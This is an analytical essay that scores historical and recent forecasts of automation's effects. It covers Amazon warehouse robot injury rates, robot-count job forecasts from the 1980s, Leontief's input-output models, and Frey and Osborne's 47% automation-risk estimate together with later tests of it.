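*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, helps to explain the disagreement. It compared injury records from Amazon fulfilment centres with and without robots. The robotic centres had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. Not having to climb ladders or dodge forklifts makes a worker less likely to break a bone, but repeating the same movement thousands of times a shift makes a shoulder strain more likely.

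An injury rate can go up or down depending on which injuries it counts. Reveal counted an injury as serious if the worker needed days off or restricted duties. That includes a strained shoulder that puts a picker on light work for a week, which other researchers might class as minor. The periods studied also differ, and Amazon may have improved its robotic sites after 2019.

### How a faster pace offsets safer tasks

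The number of injuries per hour is the risk of each task multiplied by the number of tasks per hour:

injuries per hour = injuries per item picked × items picked per hour

Reveal reported that Amazon expected pickers to handle about 100 items an hour before robots were introduced and up to 400 afterwards. At four times the pace, the injury risk per pick would have to fall by 75% to keep a worker's hourly risk the same. If robots only halved the risk per pick, pickers would be injured twice as often per hour (0.5 × 4).

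If robots let an Amazon warehouse pick the same number of orders in a quarter of the hours, but injuries per hour doubled, the warehouse would have half as many injuries in total and per parcel, even though each hour of picking had become twice as dangerous. A forecast that robots will "reduce injuries" is therefore impossible to score unless the forecaster says whether that means injuries per worker, per hour or per item.

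There is some direct evidence that the pace of work affects injuries. In 2020, during the pandemic, Amazon relaxed its productivity quotas for several months and then brought them back. Its US warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2020 and 6.8 in 2021, according to the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions that analyses Amazon's OSHA records. This evidence is only suggestive, because the pandemic changed much else in those warehouses and the coalition wants to organise Amazon's workers.

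A US Senate committee's majority staff reported in December 2024 that an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, had also linked faster work to more injuries. Amazon replied that the study's method was flawed and that a later internal review had rejected its findings.

Munich taxi drivers with better brakes could use them either to drive more safely or to reach the next passenger sooner. In the warehouse, managers make that choice by setting the quota, so an engineer who knows only what the robot does can't forecast the injury rate.

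### Amazon's targets

Amazon also aimed to cut its injury rate by 20% in 2018 and by 5% in 2019, but the rate rose in both years, according to internal documents that Reveal obtained.

In 2021 Amazon announced a target of halving its recordable injury rate by 2025. It later reported that its worldwide rate fell 34% from 2019 to 2024, an average of about 8% a year. Another year at that pace would bring the reduction to about 39%, a near miss under the 30% rule. Meeting the target would have taken a cut of about 24% in 2025 alone.

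Using 2019 as the starting point makes the improvement look larger, because the company's US injury rate had already dropped by the time it announced the target. Measured from 2020, the improvement is much smaller, and the company missed the target.

Amazon also reported that injuries causing lost time had fallen 65% since 2019, almost twice the reduction in all recordable injuries. This is consistent with the finding that severe injuries fall more than minor ones. It could also mean that Amazon now gives more injured people light duties instead of time off, which lowers the lost-time rate without preventing injuries.

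## Job forecasts from counts of robots and models of the whole economy

Many people have forecast how many jobs robots would take, but there are hardly any such forecasts for the injuries they would prevent. The oldest job forecasts were for dates that passed decades ago.

### The 1960s

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Machines still can't, 61 years later, so the forecast has a delay factor of at least 3. Simon was much more accurate about jobs, expecting people to stay employed by moving to the work in which machines had the smallest advantage. In 1966 he called automation a bogeyman that distracted people from real problems.

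A year before Simon's forecast, a group of academics and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. One of its three revolutions was "cybernation", the combination of computers and automatic machines. The group expected cybernation to produce almost unlimited output with less and less labour, and wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. The memorandum gave no date for mass unemployment, so its forecast can't be scored precisely, but the number of Americans with jobs rose from about 69 million in 1964 to 97 million in 1980.

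Johnson appointed a national commission on automation in 1964. It reported in 1966 that a sluggish economy had caused most of the unemployment, and that mass unemployment from technology was unlikely if the government kept demand growing. By then the unemployment rate had fallen from 5.2% to 3.8%, according to the National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987). The commission was right about the cause, but like the memorandum, it wrongly expected the fast productivity growth of the post-war years to continue. It warned of a "glut of productivity", but productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s.

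Narrower forecasts from those years also failed. Walter Buckingham wrote around the 1961 recession that 160,000 unemployed people in Detroit would probably never go back to making cars. But the car industry set new employment records in the mid-1960s and again in 1978. Forecasters also expected office computers to displace large numbers of clerks. Instead, the number of clerical workers in the US grew from about 10 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980, and their share of all employment rose from 15% to 19%, according to Riche (1982), an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

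### Counting the robots

Worry about automation returned with the recession of the early 1980s, when unemployment passed 10% and robots appeared on magazine covers. The analyst Pat Choate warned that 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers, and about as many in services, would probably lose their existing jobs, many of them by the late 1980s. Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole instead expected robots to create work, with up to 1.5 million technicians looking after them by 1990.

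Two economists at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research centre in Michigan, saw that neither claim fitted any plausible number of robots. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, noted that even the industry's optimists expected no more than 150,000 robots in the United States by 1990. For Cetron and O'Toole to be right, each robot would need ten technicians. Hunt and Hunt forecast the number of robots first and worked out the jobs from that:

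net jobs lost = robots in use × jobs replaced per robot − jobs created

They based the second term on what robot users told them, which was that one robot did the work of one person per shift. They assumed two shifts a day, so each robot replaced two jobs. They then estimated the jobs created at the firms that would build, supply, install and maintain the robots.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in use, 1990 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
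| Jobs replaced | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Jobs created | 32,000 | 64,000 |
| Net jobs lost | 68,000 | 136,000 |

Hunt and Hunt also forecast that robots would eliminate 27% to 37% of car painters' jobs but only 6% to 11% of all semi-skilled and unskilled jobs in the car industry. They expected few dismissals, because enough workers leave factories every year anyway. Instead, young people would lose out because the factories would stop hiring.

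The country had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982 and slightly more than 25,000 in 1986. Smooth growth to Hunt and Hunt's 1990 range would have put the number between 18,600 and 26,300 at the end of 1986, so their forecast looked excellent at the halfway point. Then growth slowed. If firms had kept adding about 4,500 robots a year, as they did from 1982 to 1986, the stock would have reached about 43,000 in 1990. That estimate is unlikely to be too low, since industry figures for 1993 show about 50,000. It is 14% below the bottom of Hunt and Hunt's range, which makes their forecast a near miss.

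The other forecasters were further off. Hunt and Hunt collected five rival estimates, and the economist David Howell published another in 1985.

| Forecaster | Robots expected in 1990 | Forecast divided by 43,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000 to 100,000 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000 to 100,000 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000 to 95,000 | 2.2 |
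| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 | 2.8 |
| Poll of experts, mostly from firms that used robots | 150,000 | 3.5 |
| Joseph Engelberger, head of the largest US robot maker | 150,000 | 3.5 |
| Howell | 72,000 to 285,000 | 1.7 to 6.6 |

All of these forecasts were too high because they overestimated the adoption share. Much of the error came from the growth rates they assumed. Hunt and Hunt calculated that 6,800 robots would become about 55,000 in eight years at 30% annual growth and about 100,000 at 40%. Nobody could tell from a few years of sales which rate was right.

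The same book included a better guide to how fast robots would spread, the record of numerically controlled machine tools. These tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, were an earlier factory technology with similar costs and similar demands on staff. Their number grew by 36% in 1966, but the growth rate fell to 6% by 1971 and then stayed between 11% and 16% from 1973 to 1981. Growth in robots slowed too. Their number roughly doubled between 1986 and 1993, which is about 10% a year. Hunt and Hunt argued for caution based on this comparison, the shortage of trained engineers, and the fact that the robot itself made up less than half the cost of installing one. Their forecast would have been better if they had given the comparison more weight.

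No one recorded how many jobs robots had replaced by 1990, but by Hunt and Hunt's ratios, 43,000 robots would have replaced 86,000 jobs and created about 28,000, a net loss of 58,000. That is 0.3% of the 17.7 million Americans who worked in manufacturing in 1990, and manufacturing employment was slightly higher that year than in 1982. Choate's forecast in the millions was therefore clearly wrong. Howell's forecast of a net loss of 168,000 to 718,000 jobs was probably wrong too. Its range is wide almost entirely because the number of robots varies, as the net loss per robot stays between 2.3 and 2.5 jobs.

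Congress's Office of Technology Assessment did well with a vaguer forecast in 1984. In *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, it predicted that manufacturing would have fewer jobs but that national unemployment would not necessarily be significant in the 1980s or 1990s. Unemployment was 4% in 2000.

### What robots could do

The best-known robot study of the period did not count robots at all. Ayres and Miller (1981), in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, asked firms what share of the work in each factory occupation robots could do. They distinguished robots already on sale from a coming generation with simple senses of sight and touch. The 16 responses, weighted by the size of the firm, gave these averages for three of the occupations:

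| Occupation | Robots on sale in 1981 | Robots with simple senses |
|---|---|---|
| Production painters | 44% | 66% |
| Welders and flame cutters | 27% | 49% |
| Assemblers | 10% | 30% |

Extended to all of manufacturing, the survey implied that the first kind of robot could replace about 1 million of the 8 million machine operators and similar workers, and the second kind 3 million. Ayres and Miller thought this would take at least twenty years, and that more sophisticated robots might conceivably replace almost all of the 8 million by 2025.

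These are exposure estimates, so forecasting job losses from them also requires an estimate of how much of that work firms would automate. People at the time compared Ayres and Miller's millions with Hunt and Hunt's 68,000 to 136,000, although only the second estimate took into account how many robots firms would buy. The National Academies pointed out that almost all the firms in Ayres and Miller's sample were in the car industry, where robots suited an unusually large share of the work.

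The 2025 statement is impossible to refute because it says only that the outcome was "conceivable". As a forecast, it would have been badly wrong, because the United States still had around 2 million assemblers alone in the mid-2020s. Robot adoption again fell far short. The country had about 380,000 industrial robots in 2023. At two jobs each, they would do the work of 760,000 people, fewer than the 1 million that Ayres and Miller thought the robots of 1981 could replace.

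Their conclusions were less alarming than their numbers. They called the transition "hardly catastrophic on a national scale", expected most new jobs to appear outside manufacturing, and thought office automation would matter more than robots.

### A table of the whole economy

A robot count leaves out the rest of the economy. A car plant that replaces welders with robots may buy more electronics, and the electronics firm then buys more copper. Wassily Leontief won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for input-output analysis, a method of tracing such effects. It starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of its own product.

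In matrix form, **x** = A**x** + **d**, where **x** is the list of every industry's output, A is the table of what each industry buys from every industry per dollar of its own output, and **d** is final demand, which is what households, governments, investors and foreign buyers buy. Solving for output gives **x** = (I − A)⁻¹**d**, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying each industry's output by its workers per dollar of output, then adding across industries, gives the labour the economy needs.

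Suppose an economy makes only cars and steel. Every dollar of cars uses 30 cents of steel, every dollar of steel uses 10 cents of cars, and final buyers want $97 million of cars. The car industry must then make $100 million of cars and the steel industry $30 million of steel. If cars take five workers per million dollars and steel takes four, the economy needs 500 + 120 = 620 workers. If robots cut the number for cars to four and ten people find work making the robots, the same output takes 400 + 120 + 10 = 530 workers, about 15% fewer.

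Leontief and Duchin modeled the whole economy in the mid-1980s, dividing it into 89 industries. Their reference case assumed that technology stayed as it was in 1980. In their fast-automation case, computers, robots and office machines spread quickly, and the economy needed over 11 million fewer workers than in the reference case in 1990 (8.5%) and over 20 million fewer in 2000 (11.7%).

Those millions are the difference between the workers needed in the automated economy of 2000 and in one that still runs on 1980 technology, with the same final demand in both. They are not a count of unemployed people. In the example, if cheaper cars raised orders by 17%, all 620 workers would be needed again. Leontief and Duchin did not expect dramatic unemployment by 2000, provided the economy managed the change smoothly. Their percentages imply that the automated economy would still need about 150 million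 workers in 2000, when the American labour force had 143 million people.

The forecast can't be scored because it is a comparison with an economy that never existed. It implied a total of about 118 million workers in 1990, and 119 million people had jobs that year. This match is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate, because the total depends mostly on the demand forecast, which Leontief and Duchin took from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

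The parts of the model look worse. Leontief and Duchin let only computer-based technology change, so farming gained workers by 2000 in their results as demand for food grew and nothing else in agriculture improved. They also did not let falling costs raise demand. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, objected that cheaper office work would lower the price of services such as banking, that people would buy more of them, and that firms would invent new ones. Past data supported them. Of about 4 million clerical jobs added between 1972 and 1982, some 3 million came from growth of the whole economy and 600,000 from the growth of industries that employ many clerks. But Hunt and Hunt were too optimistic about the next decade, when clerical jobs grew much more slowly than other jobs, which they had thought could hardly happen.

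Manufacturing shows how much the fixed-demand assumption matters. Hunt and Hunt calculated in 1983 that, at the productivity growth of the late 1970s, factories making the same output as in 1978 would need 4.6 million fewer workers by 1990. Manufacturing employment actually fell by only 1 to 1.5 million, because output grew. A study by Young and Lawson, summarised by the National Academies, found the same pattern across the economy between 1972 and 1984. New technology cut the labour needed per unit of output in 65 of 79 industries, but growing demand more than offset this in 44 of the 79.

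Leontief was gloomier outside the model. In 1982 he wrote in *Scientific American* that unemployment was rising from one business cycle to the next, and in 1983 he compared workers to the horses that farmers replaced with tractors. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that unemployment then fell to 5.5% or lower in several later periods, so the rising trend he described did not continue. Leontief was right that the gains would be shared unequally, but he treated the amount of work to be done as nearly fixed and wrote very little about new industries.

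New kinds of work turned out to matter a great deal. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, report that about 70% of American software developers in 2000 had new job titles. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, used four decades of data from many rich countries to measure whether job gains elsewhere offset the jobs lost to automation. Automation reduced employment in the industries where it happened, but gains in the industries that bought their products, and higher spending overall, more than made up for the loss. Workers' share of income still fell.

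### What robots did to employment

Economists could better test the jobs-per-robot figure once robots had spread unevenly across the country. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published the best-known estimate in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They combined the International Federation of Robotics' robot counts for 19 industries, as Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* explains, with official data on American jobs and wages from 1990 to 2007.

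The robot counts cover whole countries, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to estimate how exposed each local labour market was. They multiplied each industry's share of local jobs by the number of robots it added per worker nationally. Detroit scores very high because of its car plants. American carmakers might have bought robots because they were already in trouble. To account for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo also used the number of robots that the same industries added in Europe, which problems in American industries are unlikely to have caused.

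One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of local people with jobs by about 0.4 percentage points, or roughly six jobs per robot. Other areas gained some jobs because they could buy cheaper goods. After accounting for those gains, the share of people with jobs fell by 0.2 points nationally, and wages fell by 0.42%. There are about 1,650 adults for every thousand workers, so the national fall amounts to 3.3 jobs per robot.

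The local figure is more reliable than the national one. Comparing areas can reveal that Detroit did worse than Denver but misses any effect robots had on both, so the national figure depends on a model of trade between areas. An earlier draft, from 2017, gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 points.

Hunt and Hunt had assumed that each robot would eliminate two jobs, before counting new ones, so they probably underestimated the effect of each robot while overestimating how many there would be. At 3.3 jobs each, the robots added between 1993 and 2007, about one per thousand workers, eliminated around 400,000 jobs, compared with the 3.8 million that manufacturing lost between 1990 and 2007. National totals can also hide the effect of robots. The Century Foundation estimated that the share of young, less-educated workers in the Midwest with jobs rose from 34% to 45.5% in the recovery after 2009, and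 that without the recovery, robots would have cut it to about 30%.

Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States but no overall job loss from them. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar method to the years 1994 to 2014 and found that each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs, while service firms added about as many. Workers already in the factories mostly stayed with their employers, and the loss fell on young people whom the factories didn't hire. Hunt and Hunt had forecast the same for the United States. Germany's strong unions and works councils, and its large exports of cars and machinery, may explain part of the difference between the countries.

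Results look even better in studies of individual firms. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that firms that bought robots raised output by 20% to 25% within four years and employed about 10% more people. Firms that didn't buy robots lost jobs to those that did.

That last finding explains how employment can rise at a firm while falling across its industry. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found the same pattern in France. Firms that adopted robots added jobs, but their competitors lost more jobs than the adopters gained. When robot-using firms' share of an industry rose by 20 percentage points, total industry employment fell by about 1.6%.

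## Job forecasts from scores of how automatable each occupation is

By the early 2010s software could recognise images, translate text and steer a car on a mapped road, so machines might take over jobs well beyond factories. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the Oxford machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, scored 702 American occupations by how likely it was that computers could do them. It put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. According to Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019), more than 4,100 other works had cited the study by August 2019.

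Like Ayres and Miller's 1981 survey of factory work, the study estimates what machines could do but not how many of them employers would buy.

### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne took their descriptions of occupations from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation and rates the abilities it requires. The 702 occupations with usable data had 138 million jobs in 2010, about 97% of the total.

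Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about and read their O\*NET descriptions. They labeled an occupation 1 if the best computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given the necessary data, and 0 if not. They counted a task as doable even if employers would have to simplify it first. By Coelli and Borland's count, 37 occupations were labeled 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, accountants, loan officers and fast-food cooks, and 33 were labeled 0, including physicians, clergy, lawyers, plumbers and hotel maids.

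**Features.** Frey and Osborne argued that three things would hold computers back for the next decade or two. They picked nine O\*NET ratings to measure them:

- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces.
- Creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

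**Classifier.** The nine ratings place each occupation at a point in a nine-dimensional space. A statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, then gives each point a hidden value *f* that depends mostly on the labelled occupations nearby. The influence of a labelled occupation at distance *d* fades in proportion to e^(−*d*²/2*ℓ*²), where *ℓ* sets how quickly it fades. The model turns *f* into a probability:

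probability of automation = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

An occupation surrounded by occupations labelled 1 might have an *f* of 2, which gives a probability of 88%, while one far from any labelled occupation has an *f* near 0, which gives about 50%.

To check the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half. They did this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the model scored the first higher about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They took this as evidence that their judgements were sound and that a slightly different set of 70 would have changed little. But the same group had labelled both halves, so the test could not detect mistakes the group made consistently. The model learned to reproduce the group's judgements, without any data on actual automation.

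Frey and Osborne called a score of at least 0.7 high risk and a score below 0.3 low risk. High-risk occupations had 47% of the jobs, or about 65 million, medium-risk occupations had 19%, and low-risk occupations had 33%. The high-risk group included most transport and logistics workers, most office support workers and most production workers.

### What the 47% predicts

"The Future of Employment" (2013) states, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." It leaves out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, as well as how jobs change when a computer takes over only some of the tasks.

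Elsewhere in the study, they said the high-risk jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", and they treated the scores as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring occupations automated "relatively soon". The method doesn't support a timeline, because the labels had no dates. A score of 0.95 means only that an occupation closely resembles those the group had labelled 1.

Frey and Osborne's scores cluster near 0 and 1, and from this they expected a first wave of automation, then a plateau, then a second wave. Coelli and Borland think the clustering more likely comes from the statistical model and the nearly even split of the labels.

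The deadline is vague. A decade or two ends in 2020 or 2030 if counted from the 2010 job figures, and in 2023 or 2033 if counted from publication.

The 47% also depends heavily on the cut-off, which has no natural value. Coelli and Borland calculated that the high-risk share would be 64% of jobs with a cut-off of 0.5, 31% with 0.9 and 17% with 0.95. If the scores were true probabilities, no cut-off would be necessary. The expected share of automatable jobs would be the average score, weighted by each occupation's share of jobs, which is at least 52% on Coelli and Borland's figures.

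### Problems with the labels

The classifier only extends the group's 70 judgements to other occupations, so the forecast is no better than those judgements. Coelli and Borland doubt many of them. The group labelled accountants and auditors automatable, although O\*NET lists interviewing workers, advising managers and designing accounting systems among their tasks. AI systems can now do much more of this work, but the group was asked about the equipment of 2013.

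Assuming that all the data existed also left out the work of gathering it. Thirteen of the occupations labelled 1 (automatable) were non-routine office or professional work, and in 12 of them gathering information is at least as important as in the average occupation.

In Frey and Osborne's theory, handling objects is hard to automate, so occupations that need more dexterity should have lower risk scores. But the average manual dexterity rating is 22 in low-risk occupations and 36 in high-risk ones. Coelli and Borland replaced the classifier with simpler models and still found no clear sign of the expected pattern, so they attribute the problem to the labels. The group had labelled sewing machine operators, electronics assemblers and fast-food cooks as automatable, although they all work with their hands.

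Some of the model's scores also contradicted the labels. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, points out that the group labelled surveyors and judicial law clerks automatable, while the model gave them 38% and 41%. Restaurant servers had a label of 0 but a score of 94%. Frey and Osborne expected some disagreement, because they treated the labels as imperfect measurements that the model could correct. For servers, that means trusting a score based on nine ratings over the judgment of people who had labelled only the occupations they were sure about.

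*Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (Brandes and Wattenhofer, 2016) estimated the probability of automation for each task, so that the probabilities added up to the occupation's score and similar tasks got similar values. This exposed some odd scores, such as 96% for compensation and benefits managers.

*The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) collected new labels by asking experts whether algorithms or mobile robots would substitute for a significant part of a profession's characteristic tasks within ten years. This question is better because it is about what will happen by a set date, so someone can check the answers in the early 2030s. The paper also found that the forecast depends on the choice of statistical model.

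### Scoring tasks instead of whole occupations

People with the same job title may do different work. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day while another spends half the week with clients. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* that scoring whole occupations therefore overstates how many jobs machines could do.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used the Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers report their own tasks. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's automation scores for occupations varied with those tasks, then used the relationship to calculate a risk for each worker. In a 2017 follow-up, they put only 9% of US jobs at high risk.

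According to the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), researchers at the organisation, whose members are mostly rich countries, used the same survey and estimated that 14% of jobs across its members were at high risk. The share ranged from 6.5% in Norway to 34.6% in Slovakia. Hyee gives the OECD estimate for the United States as 10%. Broecke adds that another third of jobs in OECD countries could change significantly.

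Coelli and Borland think differences between workers explain little of the fall from 47% to 9%. The survey data they describe divide workers into only 39 broad occupation groups, and averaging pulls scores towards the middle. If two equally large occupations have scores of 0.95 and 0.05, half of their workers are at high risk when the occupations are scored separately. None are at high risk when the occupations are merged into one group with a score of 0.5, even though the workers' tasks are the same.

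The task-based estimates also depend on Frey and Osborne's original labels, because Arntz and colleagues fitted their model to the 2013 scores. Their 9% estimate is therefore not an independent check on the 47% estimate.

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne reject the task-based approach because a job can be automated without a machine taking over its tasks. Their example is the lamplighter. Nobody built a robot that could climb a lamppost with a torch. Electric lights made the job so easy that children could do it, and then engineers switched on whole streets from a substation. An analyst who had asked which of the lamplighter's tasks a machine could do would have called the job safe.

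This is a good argument that task counts can be too low. But Frey and Osborne's method also began with people reading lists of tasks, and it allowed for simplifying the work only as far as those people could imagine it. Their list of occupations that have already been automated also includes truck drivers, although most of them still drive.

### The same scores in other countries

Governments, banks and researchers soon applied the American scores to other countries. They matched each US occupation to its nearest local equivalent and weighted the scores by local employment. Coelli and Borland list such studies for Australia, Britain, Finland, Norway, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Africa, and one by the World Bank for 40 developing countries. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) cites estimates that 40% of jobs were at risk in Australia, 69% in India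 and 77% in China.

Applying Frey and Osborne's scores to other countries adds little evidence, because the results then differ only with each country's mix of jobs. The method assumes that a worker in India does the same tasks, with the same equipment, as someone with the same job title in the United States. It also gives its highest figures to countries where labour is cheap, although Frey and Osborne had named cheap labour as a reason for employers not to automate. India's figure of 69% is therefore almost no help in predicting when Indian employers will buy the machines.

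### What happened to the high-risk jobs

Researchers have since compared risk scores with changes in employment. Coelli and Borland used Frey and Osborne's scores for 701 US occupations. Georgieff and Milanez, in a study summarised in the OECD brief, used the OECD's task-based scores for 38 broad occupations in 21 countries. Broady, Dunson and Barr at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago also used Frey and Osborne's scores in *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), and followed 70 US occupations to 2024.

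| Test | Period | Employment change, high risk | Employment change, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | 2013–18 | +7.4% | +10.9% (all other occupations) |
| OECD | 2012–19 | +6% (riskier half) | +18% (safer half) |
| Broady and colleagues | 2019–24 | −3% | +8% (low risk) |

Coelli and Borland weighted occupations by their size. The other two averages count every occupation equally.

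Coelli and Borland tested only whether occupations with higher scores grew more slowly. They did not expect the scores to match the actual changes, since many other things affect employment. The difference in growth between high-risk occupations and the rest was small enough to be due to chance. The link was clearer when they used the full range of scores. An occupation with a score of 0 would have grown by about 13% over the five years, and one with a score of 1 by about 6%. But the scores accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations.

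Since 2003 economists have divided work into routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and non-routine ones. Employment in routine office and sales occupations grew by about 1% from 2013 to 2018, while employment in the other groups grew by 11% to 12%. After allowing for these groups, Frey and Osborne's scores no longer had a significant link with employment growth. This is partly because 19 of the 20 routine occupations among the original 70 had been labelled automatable, so the model was largely trained to recognise routine work.

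The scores also failed to predict some large changes in employment. For example, personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people, were in the high-risk group, but their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in five years.

*Oops*, published in 2022 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, extended the comparison to the end of 2021. It reports a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its job losses, so the scores explain about 7% of the variation. Employment had grown by 16.4% since 2013 among insurance underwriters, at the top of the risk ranking, and fallen by 8.9% among recreational therapists, at the bottom.

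The two extreme cases prove little, especially since about a dozen occupations shared the underwriters' score of 99%. ITIF also describes the 47% as jobs that technology would likely eliminate, but Frey and Osborne did not claim that. The correlation is more useful evidence, and it is weak but in the direction they expected.

Georgieff and Milanez found the largest difference in employment growth between safe and risky occupations. Employment grew in all 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, by 8.4% on average, partly because economies were recovering from the financial crisis. It did not grow more slowly in countries with more high-risk jobs. But within countries, employment in the riskier half of occupations grew a third as fast as in the safer half, and most of the few occupations that shrank were in the riskier half. Employment of clerical support workers outside the main office jobs fell the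 most, by 13.5%.

The OECD calls its scores "good predictors" of employment growth by occupation. But food preparation assistants, the occupation with the highest risk score, had the second-fastest growth of the 38 occupations. The study summary also doesn't compare the scores with the simple split between routine and non-routine work, so it can't show that they improve on that split.

In 2012, 74% of workers with little schooling were in the half of occupations at higher risk of automation, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. The employment rate of people with little schooling still kept pace with that of other groups, largely because there were fewer of them as demand for their work fell.

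The Chicago study has the most recent data but the least representative sample. Broady and colleagues started from a list of the occupations that generative AI can help with most and least, and found Frey and Osborne scores for 70 of them. Employment fell by 51% among telemarketers and by 47% among switchboard operators, both with scores above 0.95. On average, the medium-risk group did worse than the high-risk group, with a fall of 6%. This is because each occupation counts equally, and the number of fashion models, a very small occupation with a score of 0.98, rose by 131%. Without fashion models, the high-risk average is also about −6%.

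The five years include the pandemic, which hit some occupations much harder than others, and Broady and colleagues say their figures don't show that technology caused the changes.

### An old trend or a new one

Slower growth in high-risk occupations might mean that new technology was replacing workers, or that those occupations were already in decline. To tell which, Wynne and Derr compared each occupation's growth from 2003 to 2013 with its growth from 2013 to 2023 in *Will AI replace your job?* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2025). If the technology that worried Frey and Osborne had started to replace people, growth should have slowed more after 2013 in high-scoring occupations than in others. Wynne and Derr found no correlation between an occupation's score and the change in its growth.

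The result fits with Coelli and Borland's. Computers had been replacing routine office work for decades before 2013, and occupations that had been growing slowly continued to do so. The scores partly reflected that existing trend.

In *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, Handel (2026) also looked for a break in the trend, using US data for 2010 to 2023, and found little evidence of one. The gradual changes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected (see the section on official projections) fitted the data much better than mass job loss did.

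### Ranking and level

Whether Frey and Osborne's scores put occupations in the right order is a separate question from whether they correctly predicted how much work would disappear.

The scores had some success in ranking occupations by job growth. High-scoring occupations grew more slowly, or shrank more, in all the comparisons above except the one that looked for a change in trend. But the link is weak, and a student choosing a trade in 2013 would have done as well by avoiding routine office work as by using the scores.

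The 47% cannot be scored as a forecast of job losses, because "The Future of Employment" makes no attempt to estimate how many jobs will be lost. The popular reading, that nearly half of US jobs would be gone in ten to twenty years, was far off at the ten-year mark. High-risk occupations had more workers in 2018 than in 2013, and the country had added 16 million jobs by 2022.

The forecast's twenty-year period ends in 2033 at the latest. For even half of the 65 million high-risk jobs to disappear between the start of 2027 and the end of 2033, the country would have to lose about 4.6 million of them a year. Manufacturing lost 3.8 million jobs in total from 1990 to 2007. The employment data in these tests end in 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so the tests can't rule out a much faster change.

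Frey and Osborne's actual claim, that computers could do these jobs, is harder to judge. Driverless taxis in 14 American cities support their labelling of taxi drivers as automatable, at least in those cities. Nobody has checked every high-risk occupation to see whether a machine can now do all its tasks.

### The authors' reappraisal

In a 2023 article, ten years after their original study, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated what computers would be able to do. They described the 47% as the share of jobs "exposed" to advances in machine learning and robotics, a milder term than the original "at risk".

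Frey and Osborne changed their view most on social intelligence. In 2013 they considered jobs safe if the work required human-level social intelligence, because chatbots were so poor. They now think computers could take over many remote tasks, while work that depends on meeting in person stays with people. They concluded that generative AI recombines existing ideas well but rarely produces a new one. Frey told Fortune (2023) that it suits "sequels rather than breakthroughs". They still expected robots to struggle in untidy surroundings, where mistakes can kill.

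Frey and Osborne also changed the kind of harm they expected, from lost jobs to lower pay, which their 2013 scores did not cover. When Uber arrived in a city, satellite navigation let newcomers compete with experienced taxi drivers, and drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10% without jobs disappearing. Frey and Osborne expected generative AI to have a similar effect on writers, designers and programmers, because it would help average workers more than the best ones.

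Part of Frey and Osborne's reappraisal now looks wrong. They wrote that the language models of 2023 might already be near the limits of the technology, and that making them bigger would not greatly extend automation without a breakthrough. Programming is the clearest counterexample. According to Broady and colleagues, Spotify has announced that most of its developers now only review code that AI has written. Frey and Osborne's 2013 study had scored software engineers as low-risk, but its text was closer to what happened, saying that their work "may soon largely be computerisable".

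They also claimed some early successes, including fashion models, because companies were generating digital ones within a few years. But the number of human models in the United States more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, so the ability to automate this job has not yet led to fewer people doing it.

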